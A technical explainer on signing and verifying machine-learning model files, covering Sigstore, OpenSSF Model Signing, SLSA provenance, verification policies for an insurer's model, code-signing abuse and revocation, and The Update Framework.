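Customers who checked the signature got a correct result, since the file did come from SolarWinds and nobody had changed it since signing. CoSAI wrongly cites SolarWinds as an example of a leaked signing key. The intruders did not need the key because the company signed the backdoor for them, so better key protection would not have stopped them. The case also counts against CoSAI's claim that attackers who want to stay hidden must compromise both the system that makes an artefact and the one that signs it. Compromising the system that makes the artefact is enough if the signing system signs whatever it receives.

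The same could happen to the insurer's model. An intruder on the producer's training cluster could swap the weights after training finished but before the release script hashed them. The manifest would then list the digest of the swapped weights, the signature would still be valid, and all the insurer's servers would load them.

### Recording the build with in-toto and SLSA

A publisher can narrow this gap by signing both the file and statements about how it made the file. In-toto, whose statement format appeared earlier, was designed for this. According to *Atlas* (2025), a proposal for tracking a model's history, in-toto lets a pipeline's owner specify who should carry out each step and in what order, and lets users check that the steps were carried out that way.

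The producer of the insurer's model might work in two steps, training and packaging. The training cluster signs a statement containing the digest of the weights it produced, and the packaging system signs one containing the digest of the weights it received. If someone swaps the weights in between, the digests differ. But the swap at SolarWinds happened within a single step, so comparing digests between steps could easily have missed it.

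SLSA is concerned with what happens inside the build step. It ranks builds by how hard it would be to falsify their provenance:

| SLSA build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Mistakes, such as releasing a build of the wrong source |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changes to the file or the record after the build |
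| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own code | Tampering by another build, or by a script that forges its own record |

Level 3 would have made the SolarWinds attack harder, because the intruders would have had to break into a hardened service. The attack would still have been possible, since anyone who controls the build service can make it sign a false record.

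### Sigstore and the problem of keeping keys

All these signatures need keys. Traditionally, a publisher keeps a private key for years, during which an employee may copy it to a laptop, lose it or publish it by accident. Sigstore, a free signing service and set of tools, avoids this with keyless signing. The name is slightly misleading, since there is a key, but it exists for only a few minutes. As Sigstore's *Security model* describes it, the process works like this:

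1. The signing tool creates a key pair in memory.
2. The engineer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. An automated job presents its own workload identity instead.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a short-lived certificate that binds the public key to this identity.
4. The tool signs the artefact. The private key never reaches the disk.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and certificate with the time.

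The certificate will have expired long before the insurer's server starts, but the server only needs to establish that the producer signed while the certificate was valid. The timestamp in the log provides the evidence.

Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs until a single root hash remains, which it signs. To prove that an entry belongs to a log with *n* entries, Rekor needs to supply only about log₂ *n* hashes, or 30 for a log with a billion entries. The verifier combines them with the entry's hash and checks that the result equals the signed root. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept an earlier root could detect it.

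The log helps detect misuse but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who takes over the producer's GitHub account can get a genuine certificate and sign a malicious model. The certificate and signature become public, so the producer can find them. But Sigstore relies on users to watch for certificates issued in their names, and warns that misconduct by its own services might also go unnoticed if nobody monitors the logs. Even if the producer is watching, a server that starts five minutes after the takeover would accept the malicious model.

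### Why models need an adapted format

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (April 2025) gave Hugging Face's limit as 50 GB per file, so the producer of the insurer's model could not have uploaded the 140 GB of weights as a single file at that time. Hugging Face recommended chunks of around 20 GB, which would make seven weight files. The same repository may also offer the weights in several formats, such as safetensors and pickle, but a user needs only one of them.

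Neither of the usual ways to sign software suits models well. A Linux installation image has one checksum for the whole download. If a model were signed that way, a user who wanted only the safetensors files would have to download everything to check them. Linux packages each have their own signature, but signing each model file separately wouldn't prevent files from different releases from being mixed.

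Red Hat overstates some of the difficulties. Contrary to its claim, a verifier can check a single signature over a large model without loading the whole model into memory, because a hash function can process a file piece by piece. Sigstore's model-signing library reads 1 MB at a time by default. Red Hat also objects that a small edit to a configuration file forces the producer to sign the whole package again. A manifest also needs a new signature after such an edit, but it lets the producer reuse the digests of the unchanged files, so hashing takes a few milliseconds instead of minutes.

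CoSAI considered several existing formats for the manifest, including SPDX, an international standard for listing software components, and the container image format, but found that they all offered more than a model signature needs. Container images remain a reasonable choice for companies that already distribute software this way. Kliukovkin points to ModelPack, a specification for packaging a model like a container image, and to KitOps, a tool that makes such packages and signs them. CoSAI objects that most machine-learning developers prefer to serve a model as a plain set of files.

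### OpenSSF Model Signing, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that also hosts Sigstore, developed a signing format for plain files with Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. OpenSSF announced version 1.0 of the software on 4 April 2025 and formalised the file format as OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) that June. Version 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025, was still the version in the official documentation in June 2026. Its package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), classes the software as "alpha", a label for early versions that may still change a good deal.

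**Hashing.** The tool first computes a digest for every file in the model's folder. This is the slowest step, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, because the time it takes grows with the size of the model. The default is one SHA-256 digest per file. SHA-256 must process a file from beginning to end, so hashing a single large file uses only one processor core. To use more cores, the producer can split files into 1 GB shards and hash them in parallel.

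For the insurer's weights, that makes 140 shards. If one core hashes 1 GB a second, hashing the weights as one file takes 140 seconds, while 16 cores can hash the shards in about nine. The disk would have to supply 16 GB a second, and many disks can't. Sharding also lengthens the manifest, which needs 140 entries for the weights instead of one. BLAKE3, another hash function that the library supports, divides the work between cores by itself, so it doesn't need shards.

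The tool skips files that belong to Git, the version-control system, and the producer can exclude others, such as the README. However, excluding the chat template would allow the attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. By default, the tool stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, because the link could lead it to hash something outside the folder.

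**The manifest and the statement.** The tool lists the digests in a manifest and writes it as an in-toto statement. For the insurer's model, the statement might look like this, with shortened digests and type names, three files, and the weights in a single file for simplicity:

```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "claims-model",
      "digest": { "sha256": "4be1…c6d8" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
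  "predicate": {
    "serialization": { "method": "files", "hash_type": "sha256" },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "chat_template.jinja", "algorithm": "sha256",
        "digest": "b80e…5a92" },
      { "name": "config.json", "algorithm": "sha256",
        "digest": "27fa…113d" },
      { "name": "weights.safetensors", "algorithm": "sha256",
        "digest": "9c41…e07b" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The subject is the whole model, identified by its root digest. The "serialization" entry records how the producer hashed the files so that a verifier can hash them the same way.

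The official descriptions differ on where the file digests belong. The package page puts them in the subject, with one entry per file, and Red Hat described the same layout in April 2025. The library's documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, puts them in the predicate, as above, and hsiangjenli's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* lists verification steps that fit this layout. The difference matters because in-toto treats each subject as a separate artefact. If every file were a subject, a general-purpose in-toto tool could accept the statement as valid for config.json alone, regardless of which weights were stored with it.

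**The envelope and the signature.** The tool then puts the statement in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). The statement is written in JSON, the text format shown above, and two programs can write the same JSON content with different spacing, which changes the bytes and therefore the hash. DSSE avoids this problem by signing the exact bytes of the statement and storing them in the envelope. The verifier checks the signature before it interprets the content.

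DSSE also signs the type of the content. With *t* for the type and *b* for the statement's bytes, the tool signs the sequence

"DSSEv1", length of *t*, *t*, length of *b*, *b*

with a space between the parts. The lengths mark where each part ends. An attacker therefore can't move the boundary between them, or take a signature made for one type of document and present it as a signature for another.

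**The bundle.** Finally, the tool stores the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, usually a file called model.sig, along with material for checking the signature. Depending on the signing method, this material is a public key, a chain of certificates, or a short-lived certificate with its log entry. OMS uses the same bundle format for all of these methods, even if the producer never contacts Sigstore. The bundle is a detached signature, so it sits next to the model and leaves the model's files unchanged. CoSAI preferred this to putting signatures inside the files, which would have required a separate method for every new model format.

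The insurer's server compares its files with the signed manifest, and the check fails if any file is missing, added or changed. Rejecting added files blocks an attacker who puts a malicious pickle file in the folder, hoping the loader will pick it up.

This strictness is less helpful to a user who downloads only the safetensors files from a repository that also contains pickle files. The manifest has the information needed to check only those files, but the library as documented reports a failure if any listed file is missing. The user has to write a narrower comparison or ask the producer to sign each format as a separate release. Separate releases are safer because nobody has to decide which missing files are harmless.

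The library can sign a model without any settings, but it has no default for verification, so the user has to specify a public key, a certificate or an identity. Its developers say that no sensible default exists, and they are right, because a public key stored next to the model is not evidence of who signed it.

### Keyless signing, certificates or a bare key

Maruseac and colleagues say that a choice of signing methods lets organisations keep managing keys as they already do. But the methods differ considerably in what can go wrong.

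| | Keyless signing | Organisation's own certificate | Bare key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can steal | A login, or control of an automated job | The private key, unless it stays inside a hardware device | The private key, unless it stays inside a hardware device |
| Signing without internet access | Only with a private Sigstore service | Yes | Yes |
| Verifying without internet access | Yes, if the server already has Sigstore's root keys | Yes, if it has the root certificate | Yes, if it has the public key |
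| What becomes public | The signer's identity, the signature and the time | Nothing, unless the producer publishes it | Nothing, unless the producer publishes it |

Signing with a bare key is the simplest method. The producer generates a key pair with one command and gives the public key to the insurer. But the key doesn't contain a name or an expiry date. If someone steals the private key, they can sign models as the producer until every user removes the public key from their settings, and the producer may not know who all the users are.

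A certificate adds the name and the expiry date, and the organisation can revoke it if the key is stolen. The library can also sign with a hardware device that never releases the private key. An intruder on the signing machine could still use the device to sign a malicious model, but couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere for the next two years.

Keyless signing leaves no long-term key to steal, so the security of the signature depends on the login. An engineer's personal account may be protected only by a password and a phone. An automated job is usually the better signer because its identity is more specific. On GitHub, that identity includes the organisation, the repository, the workflow file and the branch. The insurer can require a signature from the producer's release workflow on the main branch and reject anything signed by a single employee. An attacker then has to change the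 workflow, a change that other people at the producer can review.

The public log may be a reason to avoid the method. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes the model itself and signs each version through Sigstore's public service. Anyone who reads the log could learn from the workflow's name that the insurer is working on a claims model, and from the timestamps how often it signs a new version. The weights and training data would remain secret, but a company may not want competitors to know this. It can run a private Sigstore service, but then it has to protect and monitor that service.

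The producer and the insurer might reasonably choose different methods. Keyless signing from an automated job suits a producer with thousands of unknown users, because they need only the job's name and Sigstore's root keys to verify a signature, and the log may reveal misuse. The insurer's engineers sign for perhaps a dozen servers that they control and that may lack internet access. For them, a certificate from the company's own authority, with its key in a hardware device, is easier to manage. A bare key is good enough for a trial.

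### When to sign

Google (2025) and OpenSSF both recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later use. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* envisions a training library that signs the model automatically when a developer runs the usual command to save it.

When the producer signs matters because a model often changes hands before its release. Training might finish on a Monday. An engineer then adds the chat template on Tuesday, another team tests the model on Wednesday and Thursday, and someone publishes it on Friday. If the producer signs only on Friday, the signature also covers any changes a dishonest employee made to the weights during the week. If the producer signs the weights on Monday, the release system can check them against that signature before adding its own.

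The Monday signature alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't cover the template. CoSAI therefore recommends making one attestation as early as possible after training and another at publication. The second should depend on the first, because a release system that signs whatever is in the folder on Friday repeats SolarWinds' mistake, even if the producer signed the model earlier.

If the producer rewrites the weights, for example by converting them to another number format, the earlier digests no longer match, even if the change is legitimate. Under CoSAI's rule, every such change needs a new signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines the resulting gap between the signed model and the one that runs, focusing on quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits.

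### What provenance for a training run adds

An OMS signature contains only an integrity claim. SLSA provenance for the insurer's model would list the service that ran the training, the training script's version and settings, and the digests of the base model and dataset.

The training script also shouldn't sign its own provenance, because an attacker who changes the script can make it sign a false record. From SLSA's second level upwards, the service that runs the script therefore makes the record, and at the third level the script has no access to the signing key. The insurer could then reject a correctly signed model if the record showed that it was trained on an unapproved dataset or on an engineer's own machine.

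Such a record depends on reliable digests for the inputs. *Sentry* (2025) applies Sigstore's statement, envelope and bundle to datasets as well as models, so a training run can check its data the way a server checks its weights. This would detect changes made to a dataset after its owner signed it, but not poisoned documents that were already in it.

The tools for training provenance are less mature than those for signatures. The OMS developers have a separate project, SLSA for ML, that creates provenance for models trained on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. GitHub stops jobs on its own machines after six hours, which may be long enough to train a small classifier but not a 70-billion-parameter language model. Producers usually run large training jobs on clusters they manage themselves, where engineers can log in and restart jobs by hand. Such a cluster could produce a detailed record of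 the training, but it would be unlikely to meet the isolation requirement of SLSA's third level.

CoSAI describes three maturity levels for model signing: basic integrity, signatures that link a model to its predecessors, and structured statements about how it was made and tested. OMS currently provides the first level. Its developers plan to add details such as training data and hardware to the signed statement. Until then, the producer of the insurer's model would have to record provenance in a second attestation about the same root digest, and the insurer would have to check both.

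### Which producers sign their models

NVIDIA has gone furthest. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue of models and software, since March 2025. One of these is a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1, close in size to the insurer's model, so the method evidently works at this scale. The catalogue marks signed models with a "Signed" badge.

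NVIDIA signs models just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so the signature doesn't protect against changes made during those stages. For Llama 3.1, the signature identifies NVIDIA as the publisher but isn't evidence that Meta released these weights. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download its certificate from the same service that supplies the models, so an attacker who controlled the service could replace both. The insurer should download the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and store it with its own server settings. NVIDIA also advises users to check the digest of the verification tool, which is sensible because a doctored copy could approve any model.

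IBM signs its Granite models with the keyless method, under an IBM identity. It calls the signatures experimental and warns that later changes may break compatibility. Its instructions spell the signer's email address in lower case in the text but with capital letters in the command, and a case-sensitive check would treat the two as different signers. Operators should copy the spelling from a certificate they have checked.

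Google's work on Kaggle, its platform for data scientists, was at an earlier stage in mid-2025. HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS and so has an interest in its success, reported that Google was building a prototype and that Kaggle was adopting the format.

The evidence is weaker for Hugging Face, the most important hub. When Sigstore's developers launched version 1.0, they named Hugging Face as a hub that could check signatures when users upload models, or sign models that arrive unsigned. There is no clear sign that it has done either, though producers can upload model.sig themselves like any other file. Signatures by the hub would probably offer limited protection anyway. They would show that a model hadn't changed since Hugging Face received it, but an attacker who had taken over the producer's account could upload altered weights and have them signed too.

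Before OMS, Hugging Face users could already sign the Git commits that uploaded their files. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) compared signing on Hugging Face with signing on Maven Central for Java, PyPI for Python and Docker Hub for container images. They measured how many artefacts were signed and how many of those signatures were usable, tracked both over time, and examined what happened after events such as a change in a registry's rules or a well-known attack.

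Their results suggest that the registries themselves matter most. Maven Central, which requires signatures, had far more of them than the other three registries. Good tools improved the quality of signatures, but news of attacks had little effect on how many developers signed. Because the researchers couldn't assign rules to registries at random, some of the difference may come from the kind of developer each registry attracts. The finding is still plausible, because producers do the work of signing while users get most of the benefit, so few producers will sign until someone requires it.

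The study predates OMS, which has since provided the tools but not a requirement to use them. A signature also achieves little if nobody checks it. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that producers such as NVIDIA were signing their models, but that verification was still a manual step on the servers that download them.

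## Deciding which attestations to accept

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed these exact bytes. The insurer's decision to load them should also depend on who held the key, which model they meant to sign and what has happened since, so its verification policy needs to cover these factors as well as the signature.

### The conditions of validity

First, the signature has to verify with the public key in the certificate, and every file has to match the signed manifest.

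Next, both the signer and whoever vouches for the signer's identity have to be on the insurer's list. In 2001 the certificate authority VeriSign issued two code-signing certificates in the name of "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras mention the case in *Certified Malware* (2017), a study of digitally signed Windows malware, and point out that any authority can certify any publisher, so an impostor needs to fool only the most careless one. If the insurer accepts the producer's name from only one authority, mistakes at the others don't matter. With keyless signing, the identity issuer is the login provider, and the policy should name it for the same reason.

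The policy also has to state the expected model and version, because a producer's release team signs many models with the same key. The producer's OMS statement contains the name claims-model but no version. The producer can include the version in the name, as in claims-model-5, or state it in a second attestation about the same digest.

The certificate must have been valid when the producer signed, though it may have expired since. If the authority revoked the certificate, meaning withdrew it early, the revocation's effective date must not be earlier than the signing.

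Freshness depends on how recent the insurer's information about the current version is, not on the model's age. A model signed two years ago may still be the right one to run, and one signed last month may already be obsolete. Kliukovkin leaves freshness as an open question in his design for KServe.

Finally, the operator may require further claims, such as a test result or an approved training dataset. CoSAI proposes checking these against the same policy, which can also include rules that don't depend on signed claims, such as a ban on pickle files.

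### A policy for the insurer's model

Suppose the producer signs with a certificate that lasts two years. The insurer has been running version 5 of the model since January, when it replaced the December release, version 4. Its policy might read as follows:

1. The signature verifies, and the folder contains exactly the files in the signed manifest.
2. The signer is the producer's release team, and its certificate comes from the one authority the producer uses.
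3. The signed name is claims-model-5.
4. A trusted timestamp places the signing within the certificate's validity period.
5. No revocation covers the time of signing, and the insurer's own withdrawal list contains neither this digest nor this signer at that time.
6. The insurer's release record gives version 5 as current, and an automated job signed that record within the past seven days.
7. Three more attestations refer to the same root digest: the producer's provenance record with an approved dataset, a score of at least 95 per cent from the insurer's validation team, and a clean malware scan by its security team from the past 30 days.
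8. The weights are in safetensors format, and the folder contains no Python code.

Here is how five artefacts fare if someone puts them in the bucket.

| Artefact | Is the signature correct? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5 with no signature | There is none | Refused under rule 1 |
| An altered model, signed by a stranger with a genuine certificate | Yes | Refused under rule 2 |
| The producer's fraud-detection model | Yes | Refused under rule 3 |
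| Version 4 of the claims model | Yes | Refused under rule 3 |
| An altered version 5, signed with a key that the producer later reports stolen | Yes | Refused under rule 7 at first, and under rule 5 after the report |

Four of the five models have a correct signature. The unsigned model would get through only if the insurer had recorded an exception for it. Version 4 once satisfied the whole policy, and its test result is still genuine, so it will be blocked only if the insurer has updated the version number in rule 3.

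The thief in the last row can sign as the producer but not as the insurer's validation team. Nobody at the insurer has tested his altered files, so their digest has no test result, and the server refuses to load them even before anyone discovers the theft. Requiring a second signer with a separate key is probably the most useful rule on the list.

But the thief would do better to publish an altered version 6 and wait for the insurer to adopt it. The validation team downloads it, runs its 2,000 old claims, finds nothing wrong and signs the result. The security team's scan also finds nothing. After that, only rule 5 can stop the model, and only once somebody has discovered the theft.

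The insurer could replace most of the policy with one line that pins the root digest of version 5. An engineer would apply the other rules once, when approving the version, and each server would only compare digests. This is stricter because no other model can pass, whoever signed it. It works well for one model on a dozen servers, but a company with hundreds of models and weekly releases would have hundreds of pins to update, and a team in a hurry may paste in whichever digest makes the error go away. If a signing key is stolen, a pin also stays in force until someone removes it.

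Anyone who can edit the policy can get around it. Kliukovkin proposes a cluster-wide default that teams can override for their own models only if they have cluster-level permission. Without that requirement, a careless team could turn off its own protection without anyone else noticing.

### Why a signature can outlive its certificate

Publishers usually buy code-signing certificates for one to three years. If each signature expired with its certificate, the insurer's servers would eventually reject a good model just because its certificate had expired, and the producer would have to sign all its old releases again.

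A trusted timestamp avoids this. While signing, the producer's tool sends a hash to a time-stamping authority. The authority adds the current time, signs the combination with its own key and returns it, and the producer stores the result with the signature. Let *t* be this time, *t*ᵢ the certificate's issue date and *t*ₑ its expiry date. A verifier accepts the signature if

*t*ᵢ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*ₑ

and today's date doesn't enter into it. If the authority revokes the certificate, it also sets an effective date *t*ᵣ, and the verifier then requires *t* < *t*ᵣ as well.

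The signing time has to come from someone other than the signer. A thief who copies the producer's key in March can set his computer's clock back to February. If the verifier relied on that clock, no choice of *t*ᵣ would separate the thief's signatures from the producer's. Once a key is known to be stolen, an operator should therefore reject every signature made with it that lacks a trusted timestamp.

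Timestamps help malware authors in the same way. In *Certified Malware*, all the certificates used to sign the malware had expired by the time of the study, yet 109 of the malicious programs still passed verification.

### Stuxnet and "Certified Malware"

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment programme, is the best-known case of stolen signing keys. Windows device drivers run with extensive control over a computer, so they are expected to have a signature from a trusted authority. Stuxnet's drivers met this requirement because the attackers had signed them with the keys of two Taiwanese semiconductor companies, probably after breaking into the companies' networks.

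One of the certificates belonged to Realtek, whose chips are in many ordinary PCs. A list of approved signers would have protected only operators who had left Realtek off it.

Realtek had used the same certificate to sign legitimate software both before and after the attackers signed their driver. The authority made the revocation effective from the day of the malicious signature, which also invalidated all the genuine programs Realtek had signed since then.

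Kim, Kwon and Dumitras studied how common such abuse was outside famous cases. They selected a smaller set for close study from antivirus reports on about a million malicious files with signatures. In that set, 189 malicious programs had correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates. The oldest dated from 2003, seven years before Stuxnet was discovered.

The researchers then worked out how the attackers had got each certificate. If the same certificate had also signed harmless software, they assumed it belonged to a real publisher. They concluded that attackers had probably stolen the keys of 72 certificates. Another 27 came from authorities that had failed to check an applicant properly. Of these, 22 were in the names of real people or companies unconnected to the software, and five were in the names of shell companies.

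Three more certificates belonged to developers whose computers were infected with a virus called Induc. It inserted itself into programs as the developers compiled them, and they then signed those programs. The virus spread from 180 developers' machines to 93,016 computers.

The researchers wrote to 23 of the publishers whose keys they believed had been stolen. Eight replied, and five of them had not known about the abuse. One said that every developer in the company could access the machines where it kept its keys.

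The split between theft and impersonation matters for the insurer. Both methods work on Windows because it trusts any publisher that any recognised authority has certified. The 27 certificates issued to impostors would have been useless against a policy that names one producer and one authority. A stolen key works very well, but only against operators who trust the victim it was stolen from.

### Why revocation arrives late

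By the time of the 2017 study, authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. To estimate how long the rest would remain dangerous, the researchers used survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that can include patients who are still alive when a study ends. They measured a certificate's life from its first use to sign malware until its revocation, and estimated that 80 per cent of the certificates would still be unrevoked after 5.6 years.

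Somebody has to notice the abuse before a stolen certificate can be revoked. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, found that certificate authorities took an average of 171.4 days to revoke a stolen certificate after the malware first appeared. Industry rules at the time required an authority to start investigating within 24 hours of a report and normally to revoke within seven days, so much of the delay probably came before anyone reported the abuse. The researchers also estimated that even a large antivirus company sees only about 36.5 per cent of the stolen certificates in use.

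*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study covering 3.2 million signed Windows programs that were malicious or unwanted, suggests that discovery is still slow. Malware signed with stolen keys was first detected on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, an average of 66 days after signing. In 78 per cent of thefts, the certificate was still used to sign harmless software afterwards, which suggests that the owners hadn't noticed the theft.

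The authority then has to choose the revocation's effective date. It can invalidate everything the certificate ever signed (hard revocation), or choose a later date so that software signed before then stays valid (soft revocation). Suppose a thief copied the producer's key on 3 March and used it to sign an altered version 6 of the model on 20 March. The producer discovers the theft in June but guesses that it happened in April, so the authority sets *t*ᵣ to 1 April. The altered model remains valid after the revocation because the thief signed it before that date.

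Revoked certificates regularly have the wrong revocation date. *The Broken Shield* found that such errors on 62 certificates left 402 malicious programs valid. Zhao and colleagues found wrong dates on 322 of the 1,354 revoked certificates they checked, nearly a quarter.

Verifiers also have to find out that a certificate has been revoked, either by downloading a signed list of revoked certificates or by asking the authority's server about a single one. Kim and colleagues found 788 certificates that gave no address for either method, and 278 revoked certificates that authorities had added to a list and later removed. Even with a working address, many verifiers accept the certificate if they get no answer, a practice called soft-fail checking. This lets an attacker who can block the request keep a revoked certificate in use.

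Some certificates, which Zhao and colleagues call ghost certificates, can no longer be revoked. An authority has to sign its revocation lists, and Windows expects the signature to come from the intermediate certificate that issued the bad one. Once that intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy the certificate's private key, and then it can't sign the list. Of 9,725 abused certificates that no one had revoked, 3,789 were ghost certificates. Because trusted timestamps keep signatures valid after a certificate expires, malware signed with a ghost certificate may pass signature checks indefinitely.

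Authorities had revoked 2,072 of the 11,797 certificates used to sign malware, or 17.6 per cent. That share is lower than in 2017, but authorities haven't necessarily become slower, because the two studies collected their samples differently.

All these figures are for Windows programs. A model producer with a few hundred known customers is in a better position because it can write to them on the day it discovers a theft. But it may take longer to discover one, since an altered model that misjudges certain claims doesn't look like malware to an antivirus engine. The insurer should ask the producer for direct notice of stolen keys and withdrawn models, and keep its own withdrawal list under rule 5. That list works even if the authority picks the wrong date, can't be reached or has lost the ability to revoke.

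### What short-lived certificates change

Keyless certificates expire within minutes, so a verifier accepts an expired one if the transparency log shows that the signature was recorded while the certificate was valid. This makes revocation mostly unnecessary. A thief who copies the temporary key an hour later can't use it, because the log would record a time outside the validity period. Authorities don't have to maintain lists of revoked certificates for decades, and ghost certificates are no longer a problem. In 2017, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras proposed logging signatures publicly so that outsiders could spot abuse, and Sigstore's log does this.

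But a bad signature made within those few minutes will always pass the cryptographic checks. Suppose an attacker controls the producer's release workflow from 3 June to 5 June and signs one altered model. There is no long-lived certificate to revoke, so the insurer has to withdraw its acceptance through the policy.

If the producer knows which model is bad, the insurer adds that digest to its withdrawal list. If the producer knows only when the attacker had access, the insurer can refuse everything the workflow signed between 3 and 5 June and ask for new signatures on any genuine releases from those days. This second method depends on log times that the attacker couldn't choose. If the attacker had stolen a bare key and the signatures had no timestamps, the insurer would have to reject everything the key had ever signed.

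With short-lived certificates, each operator thus keeps its own list instead of relying on a worldwide revocation system that often fails. This works well for the insurer, which has a dozen servers and one producer, but less well for a small company that downloads a model once and never hears from the producer again.

### Rollback and The Update Framework

Timestamps and revocation don't help against the old version 4 in the table, because its signature is genuine, nobody stole a key, and the producer has no reason to revoke anything. Developers of software updaters have worked on this problem for longer. The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for secure updates that its developers began in 2009, after two of them found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers.

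Besides rollback, The Update Framework's *Security* page describes other attacks that use only genuine files. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying the version the client already has to hide a newer one. An attacker can also combine files from different releases, or send a properly signed file that isn't the one the client wanted. Anyone who controls the insurer's bucket could try any of these.

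TUF counters them by dividing the signing between four roles:

| Role | What it signs | How it would work for the insurer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that clients should trust for the other roles | Offline keys, with signatures from, say, three of five people required |
| Targets | The digest and size of each file | The approved files of version 5 |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the targets lists | Prevents a mixture of December's and January's lists |
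| Timestamp | The digest of the latest snapshot, signed again at regular intervals | A daily statement of what is current |

A client that looks for updates downloads the timestamp file first. If an attacker replays last month's copy, its signature will have expired, so the client won't treat the old version as current. The client may still be unable to get the new version, since whoever controls the connection can always block the download.

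The timestamp key has to stay on a connected machine because a program uses it every day, which makes it the easiest key to steal. A thief could use it to hide updates for a while, but couldn't get their own model accepted without the targets key. Dividing the roles lets the producer keep its important keys offline.

TUF's basic rule against rollback is that a client never accepts files older than those it has already received. The insurer's servers can't apply this rule on their own, since each one starts with an empty disk and has no record of earlier files. The record of the latest version has to be kept somewhere that survives a restart and that the attacker can't write to, such as the deployment settings. Rules 3 and 6 in the insurer's policy amount to a small-scale TUF, with the approved version in the settings and a signed release record as the timestamp.

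Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular timestamps "heartbeats" and considers them by far the most controversial part of the framework, because they address a fairly narrow threat. They also create a new way to fail. If the job that signs the insurer's release record breaks over a long holiday, every server that restarts after the seventh day will refuse a good model.

Whether this is worth it depends on who chooses the version. If an engineer approves each release and writes its exact version into the settings, an attacker with access only to the bucket can't roll the servers back to an older one, and rule 6 adds little. If the servers fetch whatever the producer released last, nobody at the insurer would notice a freeze, so the heartbeat is needed.

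The insurer will sometimes want to go back to an old version, for example because version 5 turns out to misread handwritten forms. When rule 3 names an exact version, an engineer changes the 5 to a 4, a colleague reviews the edit, and a new release record follows. The policy should allow this as long as the decision is made by someone with authority over the policy, not someone who only has access to the bucket.

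### A gate with three outcomes

A load-time check ends in a yes or a no. When a model first enters a company, there is time for a third answer. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (March 2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a "promotion gate" that a model has to pass before anyone trains, fine-tunes or deploys it in a trusted environment. The gate examines two sets of claims:

- Training claims cover how the producer made the model: the data, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware, and a record of the run with the digests of its output.
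- Release claims cover how to use it safely: its name, version and digest, its file format, any bundled code, the results of malware scans, a summary of tests, and the permissions it needs, such as network access.

Each training claim is an in-toto attestation tied to the model's digest. The release claims form a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a product contains, with the scan reports and signatures attached. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and runs its own scan. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons.

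In the paper's example, a team downloads a model and its tokenizer from a public hub. The release has no signing identity, and its format allows code to run during loading. The gate scans the files and quarantines the model with a record of what is missing and how to fix it, such as by converting the weights to a safe format. The company may then load the model in an isolated environment and watch it. If the model starts unexpected programs or tries to connect to the internet, the gate blocks it.

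Quarantining unsigned models is sensible while most producers don't sign their models. A gate that blocked them all would block most of what a company wants to try, and its engineers would soon find a way round it. But the paper doesn't say precisely when to quarantine a model and when to block it. A workable rule for the insurer would be to quarantine a model for review if evidence is missing, such as a signature, and block it if evidence is false, such as when its digests don't match its signed manifest.

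A person also has to act on the outcome. That works when a data scientist is bringing in a new model, but a production server that restarts at night can only load the model or refuse it. The insurer would do best to run the gate once per model version, have it sign its decision, and have the servers check for that signature.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a four-page position paper without results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors, and to measure the delay and work the gate causes. They also plan to measure coverage, which they define as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined every model would score 100 per cent, so coverage means little without the rate of false alarms on harmless models, which they also intend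 to report.

### Malware scans as one required claim

A malware scan is a property claim in which a named party states that a specific version of a specific tool found no malware in the files with a given digest. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025), written for HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, describes scanning and the producer's signature as complementary. A scan looks for malicious content, and the signature shows that the scanned files are the ones the server is about to load.

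Pearcy uses SolarWinds as his example, arguing that customers trusted the malware because of its signature, although nobody had checked its content. The argument is fair, but scanning might not have caught the backdoor, because it was new and scanners are best at recognising known malware.

The recent cases of damaged pickle files, malicious repository code and disguised programs show that scanners can miss an attack, but not how often this happens. Without a known miss rate, it is hard to quantify how much assurance a clean scan provides.

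Backdoors in the weights are even harder to detect. Tan and colleagues accept that static analysis, which examines files without running them, can't fully detect them, and suggest additional tests for high-risk models.

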